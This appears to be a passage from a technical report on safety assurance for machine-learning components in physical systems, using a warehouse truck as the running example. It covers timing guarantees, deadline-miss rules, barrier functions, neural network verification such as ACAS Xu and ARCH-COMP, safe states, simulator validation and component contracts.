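Reserving part of a computer for the network makes its timing more predictable but does not remove every delay. In the medical-device experiment, a version of the network running on a GPU took about 10.6 ms however busy the main processor was. But the main processor normally has to start each run on the GPU. *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems* (2026) found occasional long delays even when a processor core was reserved for starting runs. The delays did not appear when the GPU started its own runs.

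### Making the timing predictable

Engineers can avoid some of this variation by fixing the amount of work and its order in advance. Que and colleagues designed one image-resizing step on the FPGA to take 688,023 cycles whatever the image contains. At 200 million cycles a second, its calculations take 3.44 ms.

Only 11.6 ms of the work on each set of images has a calculated limit of this kind. The rest depends partly on memory, which other programs can slow down. When they saturated it, one step that normally took 52.5 ms took up to 88.7 ms.

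Que and colleagues therefore added a watchdog, a mechanism that publishes the previous result, marked as stale, when a new one is late. In 300,000 test runs, a result always arrived within 110.2 ms. However, the tests used a simpler stand-in for the full system. The full system takes about 1.3 seconds to process each set of images, during which a car travelling at 15 m/s covers nearly 20 metres.

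The watchdog guarantees that a result will arrive on time, but the result may be stale. A stale result omits anyone who first appears in the missing images. The braking module therefore needs each result's age and a limit beyond which it stops using the result. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends specifying both response times and how long a learned component's output remains valid.

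Another approach is partitioning, which gives programs separate shares of a computer. Nesti and colleagues run the neural networks under Linux in one partition and the safety-critical control software in another. A small program underneath, called a hypervisor, keeps them apart by dividing the cache and reserving memory bandwidth. This stops a busy network from delaying the control software, but the network's output can still be late, so the safety-critical partition needs a simpler way to control the machine when that happens.

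In a time-triggered design, a timetable fixes when each task starts and when each message travels. *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components* (Xu, Ganguli and colleagues) describes a related rule, logical execution time. The system always applies a command at the start of the next period, even if the command was ready earlier, so the delay is constant and engineers can design the controller around it. This is particularly useful when a maker moves software to a new computer, because the delay stays the same as long as the new computer can finish within the period.

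Saito and colleagues found that merging sensor data on a fixed 100 ms cycle could add a whole cycle to the worst-case latency, or 1.5 metres of travel at 15 m/s. They switched to merging data as soon as results with the same exposure time were available. But the new design requires the cameras and the laser scanner to take their measurements in sync, so it tolerates drift less well than the old one. If the sensors drift apart, some stage eventually overruns its cycle.

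### When a machine can miss some deadlines

Guaranteeing every deadline takes a lot of resources, and many control loops don't need it. *REPOSE* (2026), which proposes a way to fit security checks into control software, cites earlier findings that tasks can often miss a deadline without much effect on safety.

An (m,k) rule requires at least m of any k consecutive runs to meet their deadlines. Under a (4,5) rule, for example, the truck's braking module could miss at most one deadline in any five consecutive runs. Like the limit on missed detections, this rule prevents a long series of misses, which a percentage limit would allow.

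The effect of a missed deadline also depends on what the system does next. It can repeat the last command or send zero, but if zero means "no braking", a truck that is already braking would release its brakes. The system can also abandon the late run, or let it finish and skip the next one. In tests on four simulated control systems, Xu and colleagues found that repeating the last command and abandoning the late run usually worked best.

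They measure safety by how far missed deadlines push the machine from its intended path:

Dev = max over t of ‖x(t) − x\*(t)‖

Here x(t) is the machine's physical state at time t, such as its position and heading, and x\*(t) is the state it would have reached without misses. The machine is safe if Dev stays below a chosen limit for every pattern of misses the rule allows.

One example is a model racing car whose steering controller runs every 20 ms and sends a zero command after a missed deadline. The limit on deviation is 0.01. If the controller never misses more than one deadline in a row, the deviation is at most 0.0070. If it can miss two in a row, the calculated bound rises to 0.0169, which is over the limit. The car is stable in both cases, meaning that it eventually returns to its course, so a proof of stability alone would not have revealed that the bound exceeds the limit.

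The second figure doesn't prove that the car is unsafe, because the method can overestimate the deviation. Over 100 runs there are about 10³⁰ possible patterns of hits and misses, too many to check one by one, so the method calculates a range that contains all the possible paths.

A faster method samples the patterns in which controllers miss their turns. Xu and colleagues applied it to five controllers on a processor that had time for only two of them in each 20 ms period. Sampling produced a schedule in 13.5 seconds, while the older method failed at one setting and took about 89 minutes at a more precise one. Because sampling can overlook a bad pattern, the researchers then calculated the exact deviations for the finished schedule.

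They report that the schedule passed this check, but in their published figures one controller, for an electric motor, has a deviation of 0.157, which exceeds the limit of 0.1. That figure may be a misprint. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the published results don't support the claim that all five controllers were safe.

Those experiments first appeared in 2022 and 2023. Xu and colleagues also describe work from 2025 that compares a fast network with a slower, more accurate one. In a simulated model car, a small on-board network had an error of about 43% and a delay of 20 ms. A larger network in the cloud had an error of about 21% but took 200 ms, including the wireless link. The car's average deviation score was 114 with the small network and 41 with the large one. It fell to 27 when the car used both, acting first on the quick estimate and then on the better one.

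A small difference in delay can change which choice is best. In another set of simulations, the cloud network alone did better than the combination when its delay was 20 ms (21 against 24), but much worse at 40 ms (43 against 25). A maker who moved the truck to a site with a slower wireless link would therefore have to repeat the comparison. These scores are also averages, so they don't show how far the car might stray in the worst case.

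An (m,k) argument also needs evidence that the machine will satisfy the (m,k) rule. A timetable can provide that evidence if every task finishes within its slot. Measurements on a shared GPU are weaker evidence, because late runs can cluster, just as missed detections do. The acceptable deviation also depends on the surroundings. A drift of 20 centimetres may be harmless in a wide aisle but cause a collision in a narrow one.

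Xu and colleagues designed many of their methods for linear systems, in which doubling a command doubles its effect. Linearity may be a reasonable approximation for a truck that makes small steering corrections, but it is a poor one for a walking robot, whose behaviour changes abruptly each time a foot lands. They also analysed late commands and inaccurate estimates separately and left the combination for future work, although a truck with a learned detector will have both problems.

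### When the fallback is a person

Some safety arguments rely on a person to take over when the automation cannot handle a situation. The latency budget then includes that person's response time, and people's response times vary far more than most computers' do.

*Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) found that drivers in a simulator took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control when nothing was urgent. A car travelling at 15 m/s covers 30 metres in 2 seconds and 390 metres in 26. A train travelling at 40 m/s covers 1,040 metres in 26 seconds, which is more than its braking distance.

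People would probably respond faster to an urgent alarm, so these are not emergency reaction times. But the range shows why an average is a poor basis for a safety argument. The taxiing example allowed the pilot 3 seconds, which is more plausible for somebody already steering and looking out of the window than for somebody who has to put down a phone. After taking hold of the controls, the person still has to work out what is happening. A remote operator has to do this through a camera, with the delay of the link added.

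An argument that relies on takeover should therefore cover who the people are, what they are doing beforehand and how long the slowest may take. It also has to include how the machine stays safe until then. The truck can stop and wait, so a slow response mostly causes delay. The fixed-wing drone has to keep flying, so it needs enough clear airspace and battery power to last until the slowest operator responds.

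## What must an assurance argument say about physical state?

A command can arrive on time and still be wrong for the machine's actual position and speed. Engineers call such quantities the plant's physical state, which, together with future commands and disturbances, determines what the plant does next. For the truck and a person standing in its path, the main quantities are the distance d to the person and the truck's speed v. The controller has only the state estimator's estimates of these values.

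### What the controller cannot observe

Part of the gap is measurement error, as when the camera estimates that a person is 3.1 metres away and the true distance is 2.9. Other parts of the state may not show up in the readings until it is too late. The truck's sensors cannot detect a person behind a rack, and they can show how slippery the floor is only once the truck brakes. If water halves the truck's deceleration from 2 to 1 m/s², its stopping distance from full speed doubles from 1 metre to 2.

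Learned components can lose information that the sensors supplied. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys learned models that predict the results of a machine's actions. Such a model's internal state summarizes past observations, and training determines what the summary keeps. Two histories may be equivalent for predicting task success but differ in something the machine needs to choose a safe action. For example, a robot might approach an obstacle that has gone out of view. If the model has lost the obstacle's location, it may predict a clear path, and the robot may then have too little time to stop.

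An assurance argument therefore has to list the state variables it relies on and separate those that sensors measure from those that engineers assume. Engineers assume the floor grip for the truck and the rail grip for the train.

### Safe sets, reachable sets and invariance

The safe set is the set of physical states in which no safety limit is broken. If the limit is "do not touch the person", every state with d above zero is in the safe set. That includes a truck half a metre away and moving at 2 m/s, even though it is certain to hit the person.

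The reachable set contains every state the system can reach from given starting states within a given time. If the whole reachable set lies inside the safe set, the system is safe for that long.

A set is invariant if a system that starts inside it never leaves. The no-contact set is not invariant, but it contains a smaller set that is, made up of the states from which the truck can stop before it reaches the person. If we ignore delay for simplicity, these are the states where d is at least v²/(2a). The truck can stay in this set by braking fully at the boundary.

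A barrier function expresses the same idea as a single number, h(x), where x is the state. It has to satisfy two conditions:

h(x) ≥ 0 on the safe set, and dh/dt ≥ −α·h(x)

For the truck, h = d − v²/(2a) is the distance that would be left if it braked fully now. The second condition limits how fast this margin may shrink, in proportion to its current size. If α is 1 per second, a margin of 2 metres may shrink by up to 2 metres per second, and a margin of 10 centimetres by up to 10 centimetres per second. A margin of zero may not shrink at all, so h never becomes negative.

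Differentiating h turns the condition into a minimum braking rate of a(1 − αh/v). At 2 m/s, the truck does not need to brake when the person is 3 metres ahead, but it must brake at 1 m/s² when the person is 2 metres ahead and at its full 2 m/s² at 1 metre. The controller, which may be a neural network, can take any action that brakes at least this hard.

The calculation assumes that the person stands still. If the person walks towards the truck at 1 m/s, h falls by 1 metre per second even under full braking, and at the boundary no command satisfies the condition. The engineer can fix this by adding to the margin the distance a person can walk while the truck brakes, which is 1 metre for a braking time of 1 second. The train in the last section braked for 50 seconds, long enough for somebody to walk onto the track from 50 metres to the side. The same mathematics applies, but if trains had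 to be able to stop for anyone within 50 metres of the line, they would hardly move through a town, so railways use fences and law instead.

### How much margin a wrong estimate needs

The controller can only calculate h for its estimate, written x̂. Suppose the estimate is never wrong by more than ε, and L is a bound on how much h can change for each unit of change in the state. The true h is then at least h(x̂) − L·ε, so the controller must keep

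h(x̂) ≥ L·ε

For an error in distance, L is 1, so if the detector misjudges distance by up to 30 centimetres, the truck must keep an extra 30 centimetres of clearance.

For an error in speed, L is the braking time v/a from the machine's top speed, which differs greatly between machines. An error of 0.1 m/s requires a margin of 10 centimetres on the truck, 25 centimetres on a car braking at 6 m/s² from 15 m/s, and 5 metres on the train. A maker who moves a speed sensor from one machine to another can keep the sensor's ε but has to recalculate L.

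Data age adds to ε as well, unless the software corrects for how far the truck has moved since the camera took the image.

The argument holds only when the bound on the error holds. If ε comes from a conformal method that is valid for 95% of approaches, the margin covers 95% of approaches. When the network fails to report a person, the estimated distance jumps to the next object in view, perhaps a wall 20 metres further on, and no practical margin covers an error that large. The safety case therefore needs a separate claim about the detector's miss rate.

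### Checking a network together with its plant

Some learned components choose the commands themselves, so nobody can read their behaviour off a formula like the one above. Engineers can check such a network and its plant together by calculating the reachable set:

1. Choose a set of starting states, such as a range of positions and speeds.
2. Calculate a range that contains every command the network could give for any state in the set.
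3. Apply all of those commands to the plant's equations for one control period, and enclose the results in a new set.
4. Repeat from the new set until the end of the chosen time horizon.
5. Check whether any of the sets touches an unsafe state.

Each step rounds outwards, so the calculated set is usually larger than the true one. If the calculated set contains no unsafe state, the modelled system is safe over that horizon. If it does contain one, the result is inconclusive until somebody finds an actual run that fails.

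Many researchers check the network alone, which is easier and which they call open-loop verification. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) gives the example of checking that a network still classifies an image correctly when the input is noisy. One of its benchmarks, ACAS Xu, illustrates what open-loop checks leave out.

### The ACAS Xu networks

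ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft that advises which way to turn when another aircraft approaches. Its designers worked out the best advice in advance and stored it in a table. According to *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced a tool for verifying neural networks, the table needed over 2 gigabytes, and 45 networks of 300 neurons each could replace it using under 3 megabytes.

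*Reluplex* checked ten properties of these networks on their own. Two of them, which require that a network never advise "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with an intruder directly ahead, held for all 42 networks tested. Another held for 41 of 45 networks, and the tool ran out of time on the other four. Each property covers one piece of advice at one moment, but whether two aircraft miss each other also depends on how they move and on the advice that follows.

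Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the whole control loop under very favourable assumptions: perfect sensors, an aircraft that followed advice exactly and at once, and an intruder that flew straight at constant speed. They started from every possible near-collision, with the two aircraft at the same height and less than 500 feet apart, and worked backwards one second at a time to find the states that could have led there. The system was unsafe if any such path led back to a start with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart. To keep the calculation finite, they rounded each state to a grid before giving it to the network.

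The search usually found a failure in under a minute, and the original system without rounding failed in the same encounters. In one, the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the advice turned it back. In another, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the near-collision, just as the angle to the intruder passed from −180 to 180 degrees, which are the same direction. The angle's value jumped although the physical state had barely changed, and Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause.

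They did prove the rounded system safe when the aircraft using it flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. They found another near-collision in the original system at 964 feet per second. Random simulation would have been a poor way to find it. In encounters where the aircraft were also getting closer in height, every 1.5 million simulated runs produced an average of 0.07 near-collisions. Across 150 million runs, none of the near-collisions occurred when the aircraft using the system was flying faster than 343 feet per second.

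This was an early prototype, so the finding doesn't apply to any later version. Work on the compressed networks has continued. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a hybrid that first looks up the current input in a small stored table and runs the network only if the table has no entry. An earlier study of this hybrid set out a certification argument based on the objectives of the forthcoming aviation standard for machine learning.

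### What the tools can prove in 2026

ARCH-COMP, an annual friendly competition, gives the clearest view of what closed-loop verification can do. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe how four tools fared on 12 benchmarks. No network had more than 1,000 neurons or 5 hidden layers, no plant had more than 12 state variables, and the time horizons ran from 0.4 to 40 seconds. These are some of the results:

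| Task | State variables | Horizon | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeps its distance from a braking car | 6 | 5 s | All four tools proved it, each in under 4 seconds |
| Quadrotor reaches and holds a height | 12 | 5 s | One tool proved it in 33 seconds and another in 58 minutes |
| Simplified aeroplane stays within limits | 12 | 2 s | Three tools found a violation |
| Cart balances a pole | 4 | 10 s | One tool proved it, with each starting range cut to 40% |
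| Spacecraft keeps to a speed limit while docking | 4 | 40 s | Unsolved, though one tool proved it for half the range of starting speeds |

The two hardest tasks have only four state variables, so size alone does not explain which tasks remain unsolved. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty of the docking task to its speed limit, which varies nonlinearly with distance. They suspect that the cart task is hard because of its rapid control steps, each of which adds some outward rounding. The four tools proved, disproved or left open almost exactly the same cases as in 2025, although one of them had become much faster.

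Training a network on whole sets of states instead of single points can make it faster to verify. In one comparison, two networks steered a simplified robot round an obstacle. The tool CORA took about 2 seconds to verify the network trained on sets and almost 7 minutes to verify the one trained on points.

Results also depend on how often the controller acts. Three tools proved that a network could bring a pendulum within its limits when it issued a command every 0.05 seconds. The fourth tool, immrax, treats control as continuous, and under that assumption the same network failed. Shortening a verified controller's control period, for example after moving it to a faster computer, would therefore require a new proof. A verifier that settles a task in continuous time also may not settle it in discrete time. *Closing the Loop* (2026) presents a verifier for systems that move in discrete time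 steps. It settled the aeroplane task and a rigid-body orientation task. CORA settled neither in discrete time, though it had settled both in ARCH-COMP's continuous-time version.

The truck's detector is well outside this range. The ARCH-COMP controllers receive the plant's state as a short list of numbers, whereas the detector receives an image, and nobody has an equation for how a warehouse full of people produces images. The longest horizon any tool proved for a full set of starting states was 20 seconds, but the truck works all day. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that engineers can reason about unlimited time by dividing the states into a finite number of cells and tracking which cells lead to which. This works best for small systems, because each additional state variable multiplies the number of cells.

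Another option is to calculate reachable sets while the machine is running. The dissertation *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Learning-Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* takes this approach, which evaluates each command by its effect on future states without analysing the network that produced it. A run-time supervisor can use the result to decide when to switch to a simpler controller.

### Starting conditions

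All of these proofs begin from declared starting states, and some of the ranges are narrow. In the car-following task, the rear car starts at between 30 and 30.2 metres per second. In one version of the aircraft task, the result changes with the initial descent rate. The intruder is about 130 feet below, and the aircraft must not come within 100 feet of its height in the next ten seconds. The tools prove that the aircraft meets this requirement if it starts out descending at 19.5 feet per second, but they find a violation at 25.5. At 22.5, the result depends on how hard the pilot responds to the advice.

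Li and colleagues warn that two methods may both claim to be robust but cover regions of operation that do not overlap. Anyone who moves a controller to another machine has to ask how that machine gets into the proven starting region and what checks that it is there. The truck starts from rest, so its check is easy. But a driver may switch on a car's automation at 20 m/s with a pedestrian already 15 metres ahead, too close for any controller to stop in time.

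### Safe states for different machines

A safe state is a condition the system can enter and remain in without unacceptable risk. For the truck, that usually means standing still. Other machines need a different safe state at least some of the time.

| Machine | Effect of stopping | Alternative | What the alternative needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Dangerous on a level crossing | Drive clear, then stop | Steering, power and sensing for several more seconds |
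| Train | Dangerous in a burning tunnel | Continue to a station or the open air | Traction power and a clear line |
| Fixed-wing drone | Impossible in the air | Circle, then land | Clear airspace, battery charge and a landing place |
| Walking robot | May make it fall | Move to a posture that is stable without power | Balance control, power and clear floor |

The truck needs only its brakes to reach its safe state. Every alternative in the table depends on equipment that may have caused the emergency, so the safety case has to show that enough of that equipment will still work.

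Circling isn't strictly a safe state for the drone, because the battery will run out. A drone surveying a narrow valley may also not have room to circle, because the circle is about 140 metres across at 20 m/s and a bank angle of 30 degrees.

The walking robot conflicts most directly with existing practice. The machinery standard IEC 60204-1 distinguishes between cutting power immediately, stopping under control and then cutting power, and stopping with the power left on. Cutting power immediately makes a two-legged robot collapse. Stopping under control first helps only if the robot ends in a posture it can hold without power, such as kneeling. It may need a few steps to reach that posture, and they might take it towards the person it detected.

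ISO is drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that balance actively. It will need to define what counts as a stop for such a machine and who may stand within falling distance. These definitions are becoming more urgent as humanoid robots become more common. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) cites a projection of about 82,000 shipped in 2026, up from roughly 2,500 in 2024, and notes that a strong wind can still knock over an advanced one.

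### Stored energy and actions that cannot be undone

Switching a machine off does not remove the energy it has stored. If the truck had a fork that held a 500-kilogram pallet 2 metres up, the pallet would store about 9,800 joules, while a one-tonne truck moving at 2 m/s has only 2,000 joules of kinetic energy. Stopping the truck removes only the kinetic energy, and a sudden stop might tip the pallet off and release the energy stored in it. Compressed air, springs and hot liquids can also hold energy after a machine is switched off. A standing 70-kilogram robot with its centre of mass 0.9 metres above the floor stores about 620 joules.

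A database can treat a group of changes as one unit, so that either all of them take effect or none do, and after an error it restores the old values. Physical actions don't come in such units, as Gill-Lakhowal (2026) points out in *Physical AI Safety*, and stopping halfway can create new risks. A controller can only try to return the plant to an earlier state by issuing further commands, and the plant has to pass through every state in between. Even if a truck that has run over someone's foot reverses to its earlier position, the injury remains.

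Restoring only the software can make matters worse. If the truck's computer restarts from a copy saved ten seconds earlier, its map shows where people were then, but the truck and the people have since moved. Restarting an Ariane 5 inertial unit in flight would not have helped either, because the unit could align itself only on the ground.

Gill-Lakhowal recommends that engineers plan for industrial robots losing permission to continue partway through a task. They would define approved ways out of each action, then test them by withdrawing permission at random moments and comparing the robot's behavior with the plan. The same test would suit emergency stops. For the truck, it would include moments when the fork is half raised or the pallet is partly on a shelf. Some actions have a point beyond which finishing is safer than stopping, and the safety case should specify that point.

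### What a simulator's record is worth on another machine

Engineers rarely stage near-collisions with real people, so much of the evidence about dangerous states comes from simulation. A simulation result is a claim that the real plant's state would follow the simulated path within some tolerance. Validating the simulator means testing that claim against measurements, and the validation holds only for the range those measurements cover.

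Suppose the truck's maker compares 200 real stops, from speeds up to 2 m/s on dry concrete, with simulated ones and finds that the braking distances agree to within 5 centimetres. This is good evidence about the truck but weak evidence about a car, because effects that hardly matter at 2 m/s, such as sliding tyres or weight shifting onto the front wheels, may dominate in an emergency stop from 20 m/s. Even if the relative error stayed the same, it might not be acceptable, since 5% of the braking distance is 5 centimetres for the truck but 50 metres for the train.

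Some of the work carries over to a new plant. If the maker has shown that the software solves its equations accurately, that remains true whichever plant the equations describe. A camera model may also remain valid if the camera is the same and the new scenes have similar light. The plant's equations and numbers need new measurements.

Equations can also be too simple to describe any real machine. The ARCH-COMP aeroplane has mass and gravity both set to 1, and its equations absorb the aerodynamic forces into the control forces. This model is suitable for comparing tools, but a proof about it would not apply to a particular aircraft. In Li and colleagues' survey, 10% of the labels on assumptions concerned fixed tools and prior information, such as simulators and risk maps. If one of these does not match the conditions where the system is used, a guarantee may fail even if the model of the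 plant's motion is accurate.

Learned simulators are harder to check than physics simulators. Wang and colleagues explain that a physics simulator may come with explicit conditions of validity, whereas a learned simulator's validity depends on its training data and how well it generalises. If the conditions are "dry floor, rigid wheels", an engineer can see that the physics simulator doesn't cover a walking robot. A learned simulator may produce convincing video of that robot even though the physics is wrong.

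Errors can also build up over a simulated run, and a planner that searches for the best outcome tends to pick actions whose results the model predicts too favourably. Checking the simulator against recordings of ordinary driving is therefore not enough, because the planner may steer towards states where the simulator is least accurate. Wang and colleagues add that a simulated evaluation is stronger evidence when the simulator is independent of the system under test. If the same warehouse recordings trained both the truck's detector and its simulator, and nobody in them crouched, the detector could pass every simulated test without being tested on a crouching person.

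## What must an assurance argument say about interfaces between components?

Two components can each do what their makers promised and still form an unsafe machine if one needs something the other's maker never promised. The truck's maker wrote both the detector and the braking module, so its engineers could resolve such gaps by talking to each other. A car maker who buys only the detector will connect it to another supplier's planner and may have only documents to rely on.

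A contract states what a component assumes about its inputs and surroundings, and what it guarantees about its outputs when those assumptions hold. *Specifying and Analyzing Networked and Layered Control Systems Operating on Multiple Clocks* (2024) compares contracts to component datasheets, which specify a chip's behaviour only within a stated range of conditions. Cimatti and Tonetta describe the reuse of existing components as one of the main goals of designing with contracts in *Contracts-refinement proof system for component-based embedded systems*.

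### Replacing and combining components

Suppose the detector's contract assumes light of at least 100 lux and guarantees that each position it reports is within 0.3 metres of the true position. The detector satisfies this contract if the guarantee holds whenever the assumption does. Below 100 lux, the contract allows any output.

A new contract refines an old one if every component that satisfies the new one can safely replace a component built to the old one. With A for an assumption and G for a guarantee, this takes two conditions:

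A_old ⇒ A_new

(A_old ∧ G_new) ⇒ G_old

The replacement must not need stronger assumptions or give weaker guarantees than the original component. A detector that works in light as low as 50 lux and is accurate to 0.2 metres passes. One that is accurate to 0.1 metres but needs 300 lux fails despite its better accuracy, because the truck may work in aisles lit at 150 lux. A maker who retrains the network regularly can apply this check to each new version.

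Composition gives the contract of two connected components. Incer, Badithela and colleagues (2023), in *Pacti*, use this standard rule, where ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not":

guarantee: (A₁ ⇒ G₁) ∧ (A₂ ⇒ G₂)

assumption: (A₁ ∧ A₂) ∨ (A₁ ∧ ¬G₁) ∨ (A₂ ∧ ¬G₂)

The last two terms of the assumption cover cases where a component fails to meet its guarantee. Pacti, the tool the paper introduces, leaves them out of its final result. It also removes any assumption that the other component's guarantee already satisfies. If the planner assumes positions accurate to 0.5 metres, the detector's 0.3 metres is good enough when the measurement is made. If we ignore data age for now, the pair then assumes only 100 lux, which a buyer can check with a light meter.

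### Circular assumptions

When two components' contracts each assume the other's guarantee, showing that both components meet their contracts does not prove that either guarantee holds. Suppose the detector's images blur above 2 m/s, so its contract assumes that the truck stays below that speed. The speed controller guarantees to keep the truck below 2 m/s, but only if the detector's reports are accurate. If the truck rolls down a ramp at 3 m/s, both guarantees may fail without either component breaking its contract, because both assumptions have failed too.

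*Requirements Analysis of a Quad-Redundant Flight Control System* (2015) describes a simpler case, in which two components each assume positive inputs and guarantee positive outputs. If each component's output is the other's input, the contracts allow all the values to be negative as well as all positive.

Engineers can often avoid this circular reasoning by arguing forward in time. They prove that both guarantees hold at the start, then that if both have held so far, each will hold at the next step. The truck starts from rest, so the first proof is easy. For the second, engineers must show that the truck cannot exceed 2 m/s before the controller has acted on the next image. *Modular Control Plane Verification via Temporal Invariants* (2022) puts time directly into the assumptions to support this kind of reasoning about computer networks.

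For systems whose state changes continuously, *Contract-Based Design for Hybrid Dynamical Systems and Invariance Properties* (2024) shows that the ordinary definition of satisfying a contract is enough for components in a chain but generally not for components in a feedback loop, and proposes a stricter definition for loops. The tool Pacti does not allow two components to be combined if each drives inputs that the other makes assumptions about. Every control loop contains feedback, so engineers will meet this problem often.

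### What a detector's interface must state

A programmer might describe the detector's output as "a list of pairs of decimal numbers", which is enough to connect the software but not to use the numbers safely.

| Item | On the truck | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Units | Metres | A planner expecting metres reads 300 centimetres as 300 metres and does not brake |
| Coordinate frame | Distance from the truck's front edge | A car's camera sits 1.5 m behind the bumper, so a person 3 m from the camera is only 1.5 m from the car |
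| Time stamp and data age | Time of exposure, at most 0.1 s ago | The planner treats an old scene as the current one |
| Uncertainty | Position within 0.3 m | The planner treats an estimate as exact |
| Validity region | Standing people up to 5 m away, in at least 100 lux | A car relies at 35 m on a figure measured at 3 m |
| "Unknown" | The camera is dazzled, or the image is unlike the training data | The planner takes an empty list to mean a clear path |

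Zheng and colleagues recommend most of these items, and add the list of object types and the evidence behind each report. The object types need definitions too, since one supplier's "person" may exclude somebody sitting on a forklift. Zheng and colleagues also recommend updating the interface document together with the model and its training data. They point out that the document only records what the component should do and under what conditions. The supplier still has to provide evidence that the component does it.

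An explicit "unknown" is useful only if the machine has a safe response to it. The contract also needs a limit on misses, because the position guarantee covers only the people the detector reports.

### The same detector at 15 metres per second

Suppose the detector guarantees a position error of up to 0.3 metres, with data up to 0.1 seconds old, and the planner assumes an error of up to 0.5 metres. While the data ages, the machine and the person move closer together. At a closing speed v, the largest error at the moment of use is

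error at use = 0.3 + 0.1v

| Situation | Closing speed (m/s) | Error at use (m) | Within 0.5 m? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck, person standing still | 2 | 0.5 | Yes, just |
| Truck, person walking towards it | 3 | 0.6 | No |
| Car, person standing still | 15 | 1.8 | No |
| Train, person standing still | 40 | 4.3 | No |

The detector's and planner's contracts are the same in every row. They are compatible only when 0.3 + 0.1v is at most 0.5, so the closing speed v must not exceed 2 m/s. That condition appears in neither contract, but it belongs in the contract for the pair. Ariane 5's inertial units also depended on a speed-related limit that nobody had written into their specification.

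Even the truck has no margin, and these figures assume a faster detector than the one in its latency budget. With the slower detector, images could be 230 ms old when they reached the braking module, and the error at 2 m/s would be 0.76 metres.

A better network would not fix the car, because even with perfect measurements, 0.1 seconds of movement at 15 m/s adds an error of 1.5 metres. With the existing 0.3-metre error, the data could be at most 13 ms old.

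The car maker could add a component that corrects each position for movement since the exposure. Pacti can help specify this component by calculating what it must do from the requirement for the whole system and the contract of an existing part. If the correction misjudged the closing speed by up to 1 m/s, it would leave an error of up to 0.1 metres, bringing the total error to as much as 0.4 metres. But the correction would rely on the time stamps, and a clock error of 40 ms adds 0.6 metres at 15 m/s, which breaks the contract again.

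Changing the planner may be easier. The car in the earlier comparison needed about 23 metres to stop from this speed, and allowing for a position error of 1.8 metres instead of 0.5 would add only 1.3 metres to that. The validity region is a harder problem, because the 0.3-metre figure comes from measurements of people a few metres away and may not hold at 25 metres.

### Contracts that hold with some probability

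A learned detector will sometimes break its guarantee, so its contract must state the probability that the guarantee holds. Gössler, Xu and Girault (2010) had already used probabilities in *Probabilistic Contracts for Component-based Design* to describe components whose behaviour engineers can observe but not explain.

Suppose the truck needs both its detector and its brakes, and each breaks its contract in at most 1 approach in 1,000. The chance that at least one fails in a given approach is then no more than the sum, 2 in 1,000. This rule, called the union bound, holds whether or not the failures are independent. Assuming independence would lower the bound only slightly, to 1.999 in 1,000.

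The bound is much less useful for unreliable components. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) gives the example of four components that each succeed 75% of the time. Their failure probabilities add up to 100%, so without further information nobody can rule out that the chain always fails.

Independence matters far more for backups. If each of the truck's two detectors fails 1 time in 1,000, and the danger arises only when both miss a person, then independent failures give a combined rate of one in a million. Without independence, the safety case can support only a rate of 1 in 1,000, because the second detector might miss the same people as the first.

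Bhardwaj and colleagues measured this effect in AI agents built on language models. In an evaluation of 18,000 tasks, two copies of one model failed together on 90% of the tasks where at least one failed. Using a different model for the second agent significantly reduced the correlation between failures, but choosing that model from a different vendor made no significant further difference. The 90% figure does not apply to cameras, but two cameras that feed the same trained network would also share its weaknesses.

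Engineers can recover some of the loss by running components together and recording how often they succeed jointly. Bhardwaj and colleagues calculate the lowest overall reliability consistent with such records. For one four-stage chain, that minimum was about 25% with records of single stages and pairs, and 41% when records of groups of three were added. They warn that the result does not transfer to a different mix of tasks, a new model version or a rearranged chain.

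*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) shows how contracts can combine proof and testing. In one example, a simulated car must keep its distance from the car ahead. It has a radar that is accurate if the car ahead is wide enough, a laser sensor that is accurate in clear air, and a camera with no guarantee of accuracy. The software uses the median of the three measured distances. When the radar and laser are both within their error limit, the median is too, whatever the camera reports.

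This proof covers 35% of the simulated conditions, so all the testing can go to the other 65%. After eight hours of testing, Vin and colleagues could claim that the car keeps its distance with a probability of at least 94.59%. Testing the whole car for the same time supported a lower bound of only 91.55%. After a change, engineers need new evidence only for the components that changed.

The example is simplified. Vin and colleagues assumed the sensor guarantees, modelled the camera's output as the true distance plus random noise, and left the gap between simulation and reality to future work. A 5% failure rate would also be far too high for a real car.

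### Parts made for an unknown machine

ISO 26262's "safety element out of context" lets a supplier develop a part before knowing which car will use it. The supplier writes down the safety requirements, integrity level and operating conditions it assumes, builds the part to meet them, and gives the list to the car maker. The car maker then checks each assumption against the actual car. If one is false, somebody must change the part or the car, or show that the difference is harmless.

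Suppliers routinely sell processors and operating systems this way, so the arrangement is practical for parts with a written specification, but that isn't evidence that cars built from such parts have fewer accidents. The arrangement also applies only within the car industry's own standard.

Learned components make the supplier's guesses harder. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) explains that AMLAS assumes the safety requirements passed down from the wider system to the learned component are correct. In the paper's example, a network that learned by trial and error fully controls a delivery vehicle. The network's safety requirements turned out to be the same as the vehicle's, such as reaching the destination with a probability of at least 0.6. A supplier could hardly develop that network without knowing the vehicle. A detector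 is easier to separate from the wider system, because engineers can describe its job as reporting people's positions.

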